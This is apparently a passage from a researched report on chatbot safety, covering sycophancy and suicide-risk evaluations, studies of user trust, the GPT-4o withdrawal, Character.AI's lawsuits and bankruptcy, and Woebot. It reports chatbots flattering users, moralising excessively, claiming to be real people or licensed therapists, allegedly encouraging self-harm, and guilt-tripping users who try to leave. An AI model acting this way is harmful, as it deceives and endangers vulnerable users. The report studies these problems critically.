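Anthropic tests for similar problems. In December 2025 it described its evaluations for suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 included user wellbeing among the standard evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model responded acceptably to 99.3 per cent of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. The model behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60 per cent of simulated conversations on the same subject, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way.

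Part of that gap is arithmetic. If each reply has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a conversation of 20 replies has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one unsafe reply. A company could truthfully report that 98 per cent of messages were safe or that a third of conversations went wrong. OpenAI reports the share of acceptable messages in its simulations and Anthropic the share of acceptable conversations, so comparing their scores directly would be misleading. The rest of the gap may come from harder scenarios or from how the model behaves in longer conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which a test of single messages cannot detect.

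The 60 per cent figure was for the model without a system prompt, as an outside developer might use it. On Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 94 per cent. Both figures exclude some further safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, and it encourages developers to add comparable protections where users may be in distress. When OpenAI still reviewed its customers' applications, its staff would have asked about such protections before launch.

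Training against flattery can make a model too negative. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that measured only flattery would have shown the improvement and missed the new problem. Someone who needs encouragement to see a doctor could be worse off with a model that has learned mainly to disagree.

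### Late adaptation

Defenders of iterative deployment can call this history a success. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days, explained the failure in unusual detail and consulted more than 170 clinicians. Within about six months it had new standard tests, and less than a year after that it was simulating whole conversations. A company locked in to the norms of 2022 would probably not have made these changes. The tests suggest that the early focus on offence and misuse was not permanent.

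Dinan and colleagues described uncritical agreement and unsafe advice as dangers in 2021, and OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, but it had no rule requiring checks for these problems before a launch. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. Path dependence would predict this difference, since the established risks already had tests, thresholds and staff, while concerns about newer ones had to be weighed against encouraging numbers.

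Present incentives explain the sequence about as well as path dependence does. Users' approval was easy to measure and good for business, until the flattery became obvious enough to embarrass OpenAI. The company then quickly reversed the update, as we would expect if incentives drove its decisions. It took six months to make the new tests standard, which seems to fit path dependence better, but writing reliable tests with clinicians takes time whatever a company's history.

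It is also unclear how often a bad result on the new tests would stop a launch. Astra had to pass alignment tests, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before wider use inside the company. Those tests check whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving people. For the simulated conversations about distress and reliance, OpenAI compares Astra with the previous model but reports no pass mark, and a model that does better than its predecessor can still be unsafe for some users.

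Anthropic's practice suggests that poor safety results are more likely to lead to fixes than to delayed releases. The company reported that its earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way of coping, though always in replies that discouraged self-harm. Anthropic changed the prompt again, called this a partial fix, and released the model.

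## What users came to expect

ChatGPT's first testers were unsure what to talk to it about. By February 2026, one in five American adults was asking chatbots for medical advice, almost as many as were using them for fun. People who use a general chatbot decide what to ask it and how much to trust its answers. They may carry habits from one use to another, as companies can.

### From fun to advice

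*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34 per cent to 44 per cent in a year, but Pew changed its question in between, so the true growth may have been somewhat different.

According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42 per cent of all adults used chatbots to search for information, 25 per cent for fun, 20 per cent for medical advice, 10 per cent for emotional support or advice, and 4 per cent for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share who got emotional support from chatbots at one in five among adults under 30. This age group was also more likely than older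 adults to expect AI to harm them and society, so people evidently seek emotional support from chatbots without thinking well of AI in general.

A single survey cannot show whether people who ask chatbots about medicine first used them for fun. Some may have ignored chatbots until they wanted advice, and so had no casual habits to carry over.

United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent. It calls the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion a myth.

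A small share of messages can come from a large share of people, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If 100 people each send 100 messages, and ten of them each send 19 about their feelings, those messages are 1.9 per cent of the total but come from 10 per cent of the people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 per cent is also more than 47 million. The two sources aren't directly comparable, since Pew asked Americans about all chatbots, but they don't contradict each other. The share of messages measures how much of ChatGPT's use is personal, while the share of people is a better guide to how many could be hurt if it handles those conversations badly.

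The share of people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support is uncertain. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, puts it at 14 per cent of American adults. The report seems to have added Pew's separate figures of 10 and 4 per cent, but some people probably gave both answers, so the true figure could be between 10 and 14. It also cites a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year, and researchers who monitored online discussion and ranked therapy and companionship as the top use. That ranking may overstate these uses, since people may be much keener to post about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that helped with a routine task.

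### Companions that do homework, assistants that listen

Customers may use a chatbot for a different purpose from the one it was sold for. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Replika, which its maker markets as a companion. They surveyed 101 users of each chatbot, all of whom had used it for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 15 from each group.

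Most people used each product mainly as its maker intended. When participants ranked 16 possible roles, they put assistant first for ChatGPT and friend first for Replika, but "advisor" ranked high for both. In the interviews, about half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks, such as writing or learning a language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users also went to it for emotional support. One man first asked ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic illness, and later started confiding in it. A student who felt isolated after moving to a new city said it helped him "like a counselor".

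The survey also distinguished emotional trust from trust in a chatbot's competence. Replika users had much more emotional trust in their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, and were more willing, for instance, to admit their worst mistakes to it. Although Replika was sold as a friend, its users trusted its competence, including its advice about school and work, about as much as ChatGPT users trusted ChatGPT's, with average scores of 4.56 and 4.49 respectively.

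The study's participants were unusually heavy users, so it cannot show how common such mixing is, and many of the ChatGPT users deliberately avoided emotional conversations. It still undermines the idea that a company can determine a product's stakes by how it labels the product. Shazeer's argument for launching a chatbot friend before a chatbot doctor depended on people keeping the two uses separate.

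### How trust might carry over

Casual use could lead to misplaced trust in four steps:

1. A chatbot succeeds repeatedly at tasks where the user can easily judge the result, such as rewording an email.
2. The user comes to think of the chatbot as reliable in general.
3. The user checks its answers less often, and so finds fewer mistakes.
4. The user brings it weightier questions with the same confidence.

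Researchers have mostly tested these links separately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people's confidence in an AI assistant carries over from one task to another. They gave 240 people ten questions in each of three subjects, in random order. A simulated assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether they or the assistant would answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

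People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next, on a new subject, about 3 to 4 points higher. If one user ended at 90 per cent and another at 50, the first would start the next task roughly 12 to 17 points ahead, so most of the 40-point gap would disappear but a substantial part would remain.

Temperament may explain some of that, because people who generally trusted automation gave higher estimates throughout. It probably does not explain all of it, because the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's first estimates on the next, and the tasks came in random order.

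Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for users to start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. If someone doesn't know how a chatbot's abilities vary, its success at one task is some reason to expect success at another. Users go wrong when they learn too slowly that the new task is different. Participants in this experiment adjusted their estimates only about half as far as the evidence justified, even though they saw the right answer every time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine seldom gets such prompt correction. Participants also handed more questions to the assistant when they thought it was more accurate, which supports the last step, but the researchers did not vary the stakes.

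For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people's expectations about one question changed, or didn't, after they saw a model answer another. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their expectations. They changed them mainly when the questions seemed related, which is sensible but can still mislead them.

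The paper illustrates this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and a stronger one that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. Users give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets every answer right. The stronger model seems good at all mathematics, so users give it equal amounts of arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus, and it gets a third of the answers wrong. Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect in real models of the time. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

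### Whether trust reduces checking

A user who checks fewer answers also finds fewer of the mistakes that would justify checking more. If a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, a user who checks 50 of those 100 will find about five mistakes. If the user later checks only 10 in 100, they will find about one, and the chatbot will seem five times as reliable unless they compare the number of mistakes with the number of answers checked.

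The evidence that trust makes people check less is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted an experimental chatbot more were less likely to check its answer against other sources. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 between people's trust in an AI assistant and their reliance on it when it was wrong.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no clear link between how much people trusted chatbots and whether they said they checked the information they got from them. Of 153 frequent users, 67 per cent said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. The correlation with trust was 0.01, and the study could rule out a moderate link but not a weak one. Its participants were mostly students, nearly half of them in computing, and they reported their own habits in answer to a single question, so they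 may believe they check more than they do.

People also respond to mistakes they see. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

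Participants lowered their bids by 6 cents, a small fall for such a large change in reliability. If they expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The 20-cent figure is only a rough benchmark, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their own instructions. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of failures on easy and hard diagrams, though they had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

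### Whether people take more care when more is at stake

Many people say they drop their casual habits for serious questions, and if so, those habits would matter much less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 51 per cent said they did so selectively, depending partly on the stakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that 38.9 per cent of people named high-stakes subjects as a reason to double-check. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students most wanted the right to approve an AI agent's work when it was drafting an email.

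Experiments show a weaker effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, with no money at stake, people with the chatbot answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were far more confident.

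The researchers then gave participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten for each wrong one, and took away nothing for "I don't know." Participants got a reminder of this before every question.

| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", without the chatbot | 32% | 41% |
| Said "I don't know", with the chatbot | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, with the chatbot | 11% | 16% |
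| Questions on which they consulted it, out of six | 5.3 | 4.5 |

People with and without the chatbot became more careful by a similar amount when they were penalized for mistakes. But those with the chatbot showed so little caution to begin with that they remained far less willing than the others to admit they didn't know. The results were much the same when the researchers displayed the chatbot's answer automatically.

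Nobody had told participants that the model was bad at film trivia. Their confidence presumably came from other experience with AI, although the researchers did not measure that. Such confidence is often reasonable, since newer models frequently answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The researchers chose a model that nearly always failed, which made the usually sound habit of trusting AI look unwise. The ten cents at stake is also a poor stand-in for what is at stake in a question about a child's health.

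Higher stakes can even make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group was told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening, with £4.50 at stake and a stricter accuracy target. The second group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. The study was small, and the difference was modest. A plausible explanation is that participants had no independent way to check a diagnosis, so the extra effort only made them less sure of themselves. A worried parent is in a better position if they can call a pharmacist and think to do so.

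### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

By August 2025, some expectations were so firm that users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and Manoli and colleagues note that it also tried to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". More protests followed in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o that February.

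Some users had lost something like a friend, and others had lost a tool they had built their work around. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and practical dependence in about 13 per cent. Nearly half of the posts that expressed practical dependence also expressed attachment, and Manoli and colleagues found a similar overlap. Many people also objected to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

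The #keep4o protest was partly about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 15 per cent described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Others complained about short notice or inadequate replacements. People might have reacted angrily to suddenly losing any product they used every day.

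Still, the episode shows that users can slow a change that may make them safer. GPT-4o's flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that April, and an updated GPT-5 later did better than GPT-4o in clinicians' comparisons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

OpenAI had a present incentive to bring GPT-4o back because paying customers wanted it, but they wanted it because they were used to it, like the typists who knew QWERTY. Their attachment did not keep the model available permanently. It may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-5, since OpenAI adjusted the new model's manner to suit people who missed GPT-4o.

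### Habit or benefit

These users may have been defending something that was good for them. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would otherwise be doing. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two conversation groups and did not fall in the other two. In another experiment, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 reported less loneliness on most days of a week than people who carried on as usual.

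So the comfort may be real for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone. One Replika user whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had a disability that kept her mostly at home, and she valued a companion that was unlikely to reject her. But the experiments did not compare chatbots with friends or family, and they lasted minutes or days, while some people had talked to GPT-4o for months.

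Most Americans with a firm opinion on using chatbots for loneliness are sceptical. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39 per cent said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for this purpose, and 19 per cent said they do more to help, according to *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). But about half of adults don't use chatbots, and public beliefs about lonely users are weak evidence of how those users fare.

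Some users do describe a habit they want to break. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependency or chatbots displacing relationships, and another 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People join such forums because something has gone wrong, just as people joined #keep4o because they loved the model, so neither group is typical of users.

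The same person can also both benefit and become dependent, and may feel less lonely each evening while finding it harder to stop using the chatbot. To tell how much GPT-4o's users had lost, researchers would need to measure their wellbeing before the change and again months later. Habit would explain much of the protest if users were soon as well off with another model, or with none. If they remained lonelier, OpenAI had taken away something of value, and it would have a greater duty to give notice and help people through the change.

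## Companion chatbots sold as entertainment

The users who protested at losing GPT-4o had grown attached to a general assistant. Character.AI, by contrast, sold conversation with invented characters as entertainment from the start. Its history is the clearest record of what happened when people turned to such a product for comfort. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer argued that a company could launch a chatbot friend quickly because a friend, unlike a doctor, is allowed to make things up. Character.AI still called itself an entertainment platform in October 2026, by which time it had settled lawsuits from young users' families and filed for bankruptcy.

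### Characters that seem real

Users chat with characters based on celebrities or fictional figures, or with characters that they or other users have created. The creator supplies details such as a name and a description, and the company's language model uses them to generate the character's replies.

The app carried a notice reminding users that the characters' words were invented, but much else about it suggested otherwise. According to allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", three dots appeared as if somebody were typing, and many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by an American consumer group that considers these products unsafe, adds that the company marketed them as "AI that feels alive". One of its advertisements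 presented characters as people working in an office.

The notice that characters invent things was a reasonable warning about false statements, since users who know this have less reason to trust what a character says about a medicine. But it did not address dependence, because a person can know that a character is fictional and still depend on it.

Many young people use companion chatbots for more than fun. Public Citizen cites a July 2025 survey of more than 1,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense, a children's media research group. Nearly three-quarters had used an AI companion, and about a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of with a person. About 21 per cent found these conversations as satisfying as talking to real friends, and 10 per cent found them more satisfying. In another survey of 1,000 teenagers, by the British charity Internet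 Matters, 12 per cent of those who used companions said they had nobody else to talk to; the figure was 23 per cent among children with disabilities or other particular needs. Both surveys covered companion chatbots in general, so neither measured how many people relied on Character.AI.

### Age rules

Another parent who sued told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's store presented the app as fun and safe for ages 12 and over when their teenage son downloaded it in 2023. Character.AI tightened its rules for young users in stages.

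| Date | Rule for young users |
|---|---|
| Until August 2024 | Age rating of 12 and over |
| By October 2025 | A separate model for teenagers, and optional summaries of a child's activity for parents |
| 29 October 2025 | Announcement that open-ended chat for under-18s would end, with a limit of two hours a day until then |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for ending open-ended chat for under-18s |

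Character.AI's earlier safeguards for teenagers relied on the age users gave, which is easy to fake, as techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* points out. In October 2025 the company said it would identify under-18s and build them a separate product without open-ended chat. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers.

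Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the people suing, called the ban a "good first step" in a statement to Fortune (2025). She said the company had not explained how it would check ages while protecting privacy, or addressed how suddenly losing a chatbot might affect young people who depended on it. She also objected that the ban left in place the design features that encourage dependence, which affect adults too.

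Her worry about a sudden loss was realistic. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that young users flooded online forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens". If Character.AI had set the limit before launch, nobody would have lost a confidant. The longer it waited, the more teenagers formed attachments that a ban would break, which made the limit harder to impose. The company still imposed it, but not until a year after the first lawsuit over a child's death.

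### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought that lawsuit in October 2024 against Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app in April 2023, at age 14. According to her complaint, he became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

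Sewell died by suicide on 28 February 2024, moments after the character urged him to "come home" in their last exchange. A reader who did not know what he meant by those words would take them for ordinary romantic role-play. Dinan and colleagues had warned in 2021 about replies that are dangerous only in context.

On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether they could support a legal claim, so her ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death or that the allegations about its design were accurate.

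The judge let Garcia proceed with her claims for wrongful death, product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her, and dismissed Google's parent company, which Garcia had agreed to drop. On negligence, the judge reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk.

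Google stayed in the case partly because of what its staff had allegedly known. Shazeer had said that large companies held back playful chatbots because of "brand risk", but the complaint alleged that Google cited its safety and fairness policies when it refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, and that employees feared users would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. If so, people in the industry had foreseen something close to the harm Garcia described. The law professor Eric Goldman replies that Google or Character.AI may have dealt with the problem after 2021, a possibility the judge could not consider so early in the case.

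#### Whether an app is a product

American law can hold the maker of a defective product responsible without proof of carelessness, but courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. The judge drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it conveyed.

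She divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. The design complaints included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Other complaints were about what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

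Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that design is part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is stronger for a character's stutter, which is both a design choice and part of what the character says, than for age checks, since a court can decide whether an app checked a child's age without reading any dialogue. Goldman also doubts that the government could constitutionally require age checks. If it couldn't, an app could hardly be defective for lacking them.

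#### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. The Supreme Court has ruled that video games are protected speech, and the defendants compared the chatbot characters to a game's software-controlled characters. The judge accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she wanted to know how a language model's output resembled a game, and thought the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a model were speech at all. She also cited a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system selects what to remove from a website.

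She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. The company's lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report from the Free Speech Center. The company also said it cared deeply about its users' safety and aimed to offer an "engaging and safe" space.

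### Settlements without a verdict

The court never returned to the question. On 7 January 2026 the parties reported that they had agreed to settle. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes a wider agreement by Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring the same claims again. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found from the court records that three other families' suits against the company ended in the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public docket.

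No court has found Character.AI liable for a death or an injury. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and a company may settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial even if it expects to win. The settlements also left other developers without a court ruling on what precautions a companion chatbot needs, though they know that a case like Garcia's can survive an early challenge.

### What the states allege

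Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the parties in Garcia announced their settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identifies the suit as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. Kentucky accuses the company of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves.

In October 2026 the state unredacted parts of its complaint. The complaint alleges that in 2025 some characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves, and that in March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report a chatbot that had told them to end their life. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the complaint states that some of the users were children but does not give their ages, and that the circumstances of the conversations remain unclear. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour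 on the current app. By then the company had added tools for intervening when users mentioned self-harm.

These are allegations, and a few conversations are not enough to establish how often characters behaved this way. If the allegations are true, characters were still encouraging self-harm after Garcia had sued and before the company closed open-ended chat to children. On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, that would be much closer to an avoidable mistake than anything the company did in 2022, because this time it had already received a detailed warning.

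When Character.AI announced the results of its sale in December 2026, its chief executive, Colin Adams, defended its record in general terms, saying that the safety of its community had "remained a priority". The statement did not address the conversations in Kentucky's complaint.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania sued on different grounds in 2026, alleging that the company had broken a state law against falsely claiming to be a licensed medical professional. The case tests the entertainment label. An actor who plays a doctor on stage does not need a licence, because the audience came to see a play. Goldman made a similar point about Garcia's complaint, writing that characters labelled as therapists sounded more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services. Pennsylvania's claim is more persuasive if users went to those characters for help rather than to act out a scene.

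### Evidence of benefit and harm

Lawsuits involve the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how companion chatbots affect most people. The short experiments on loneliness that Tappin described suggest a real benefit. Public Citizen also cites a survey of 1,000 college-aged Replika users in which 3 per cent, or about 30 people, credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. That would be a much larger benefit, even if only a few of them were right, but the survey had no comparison group, and people cannot easily tell whether they would have recovered anyway.

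*Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* suggests that companions could also help older people organise their days and medicines, and help people with autism or social anxiety practise conversation.

The main evidence of harm from ordinary use comes from a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, which Public Citizen also describes. By the end, participants who spent more time each day with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. It is difficult to know whether the heavier use or the loneliness came first. If people talk to a chatbot more when they are lonely, heavier users would end the month lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect.

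A Harvard Business School study examined 1,200 interactions on six companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika, in which users tried to say goodbye. In 37.4 per cent of cases, the chatbot used emotional manipulation to try to keep the user there, for example by implying that the user was neglecting it. These attempts often worked. Public Citizen attributes this largely to deliberate design. The figures alone cannot establish that, because a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce clinging farewells without being designed to. Still, a company that measured success by time spent on its app would have little reason to remove them.

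The findings of benefit and harm can both be true. Public Citizen argues that loneliness prompts people to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves it may leave them more isolated. This is plausible for a teenager with classmates nearby, but less so for someone who is housebound and has few people to seek out.

None of these studies could measure an effect on suicide. Public Citizen lists eleven suicides that people have attributed to companions and similar chatbots, but a count cannot show whether chatbots affect the suicide rate. Suppose that 20 million people use an app and that one in 10,000 dies by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to it. About 2,000 users would die each year even if the app were harmless, and some of them would have confided in it. To find out whether the app raised or lowered that number, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use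 it. They would also need to examine the conversations, most of which the companies hold.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company calls itself "a first in kind artificial intelligence ('AI') entertainment platform".

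The company blamed high costs, as well as possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users about "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) emphasized how much cash the company was losing. The lawsuits evidently hurt the company, but they might not have ruined it if it had been profitable.

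On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its app, brand and models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology.

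The sale covers 21 million user accounts but excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The court has not yet approved it. State regulators have objected, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The buyer has promised to maintain the company's safety standards. If it also keeps the entertainment label, that decision would be hard to attribute to the buyer's own founders, since they did not launch the product.

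### Whether the label outlived its use

Character.AI kept the entertainment label for four years, through lawsuits over children who had allegedly come to depend on its characters. The label had described only part of the product all along, so this was not simply a norm that outlived its reason. Companionship did not take the company by surprise, as Shazeer was already talking about billions of lonely people in 2023.

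The entertainment label had also come to serve a legal purpose. The company's First Amendment defence compared its characters with those in video games, and that comparison would be harder to make for a product sold as emotional support. A health label would also invite closer regulation. According to a business school case study that Public Citizen cites, Replika's own research found that heavy users were often struggling with serious problems, including trauma, terminal illness and bipolar disorder. Its managers considered turning Replika into a mental health app and decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". Those people were already using the app, so avoiding the health label spared Replika some obligations but did not remove the danger.

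Present incentives therefore explain the label about as well as habit does. The rule that let children have open-ended conversations with almost any character is better evidence that early norms persisted. When Shazeer argued for a quick launch, the only problem he addressed was that chatbots invent facts. Garcia's lawsuit alleged a different kind of harm in October 2024, but the company kept the rule for another 13 months. Even so, it may have kept the rule mainly to avoid losing young users.

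Meta, by contrast, opened BlenderBot 3 only to adults in 2022 but later let children use the AI companions it put on Facebook and Instagram. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted AI "friends" for people who feel they have too few. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta then changed its policies. The company seems to have relaxed its rules to reach a wider audience, then tightened them in response to bad publicity.

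## Health advice from general-purpose chatbots

Replika's managers kept their chatbot out of the regulated business of health care. Woebot Health, a San Francisco company, tried to enter it with a therapy chatbot but gave up in 2025. By then people were already asking ChatGPT health questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 32 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

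### The medical-device route

The chatbot Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It led people through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to challenge unhelpful thoughts. By the time CBS News reported that about 1.5 million people had used it, the company offered it only through employers and health professionals. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation can speed up the agency's review but does not authorise a company to market the treatment.

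Woebot's staff also ran trials, including an exploratory randomised trial of a version that used generative AI, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. But the company never obtained FDA authorisation. A notice in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or maternal health.

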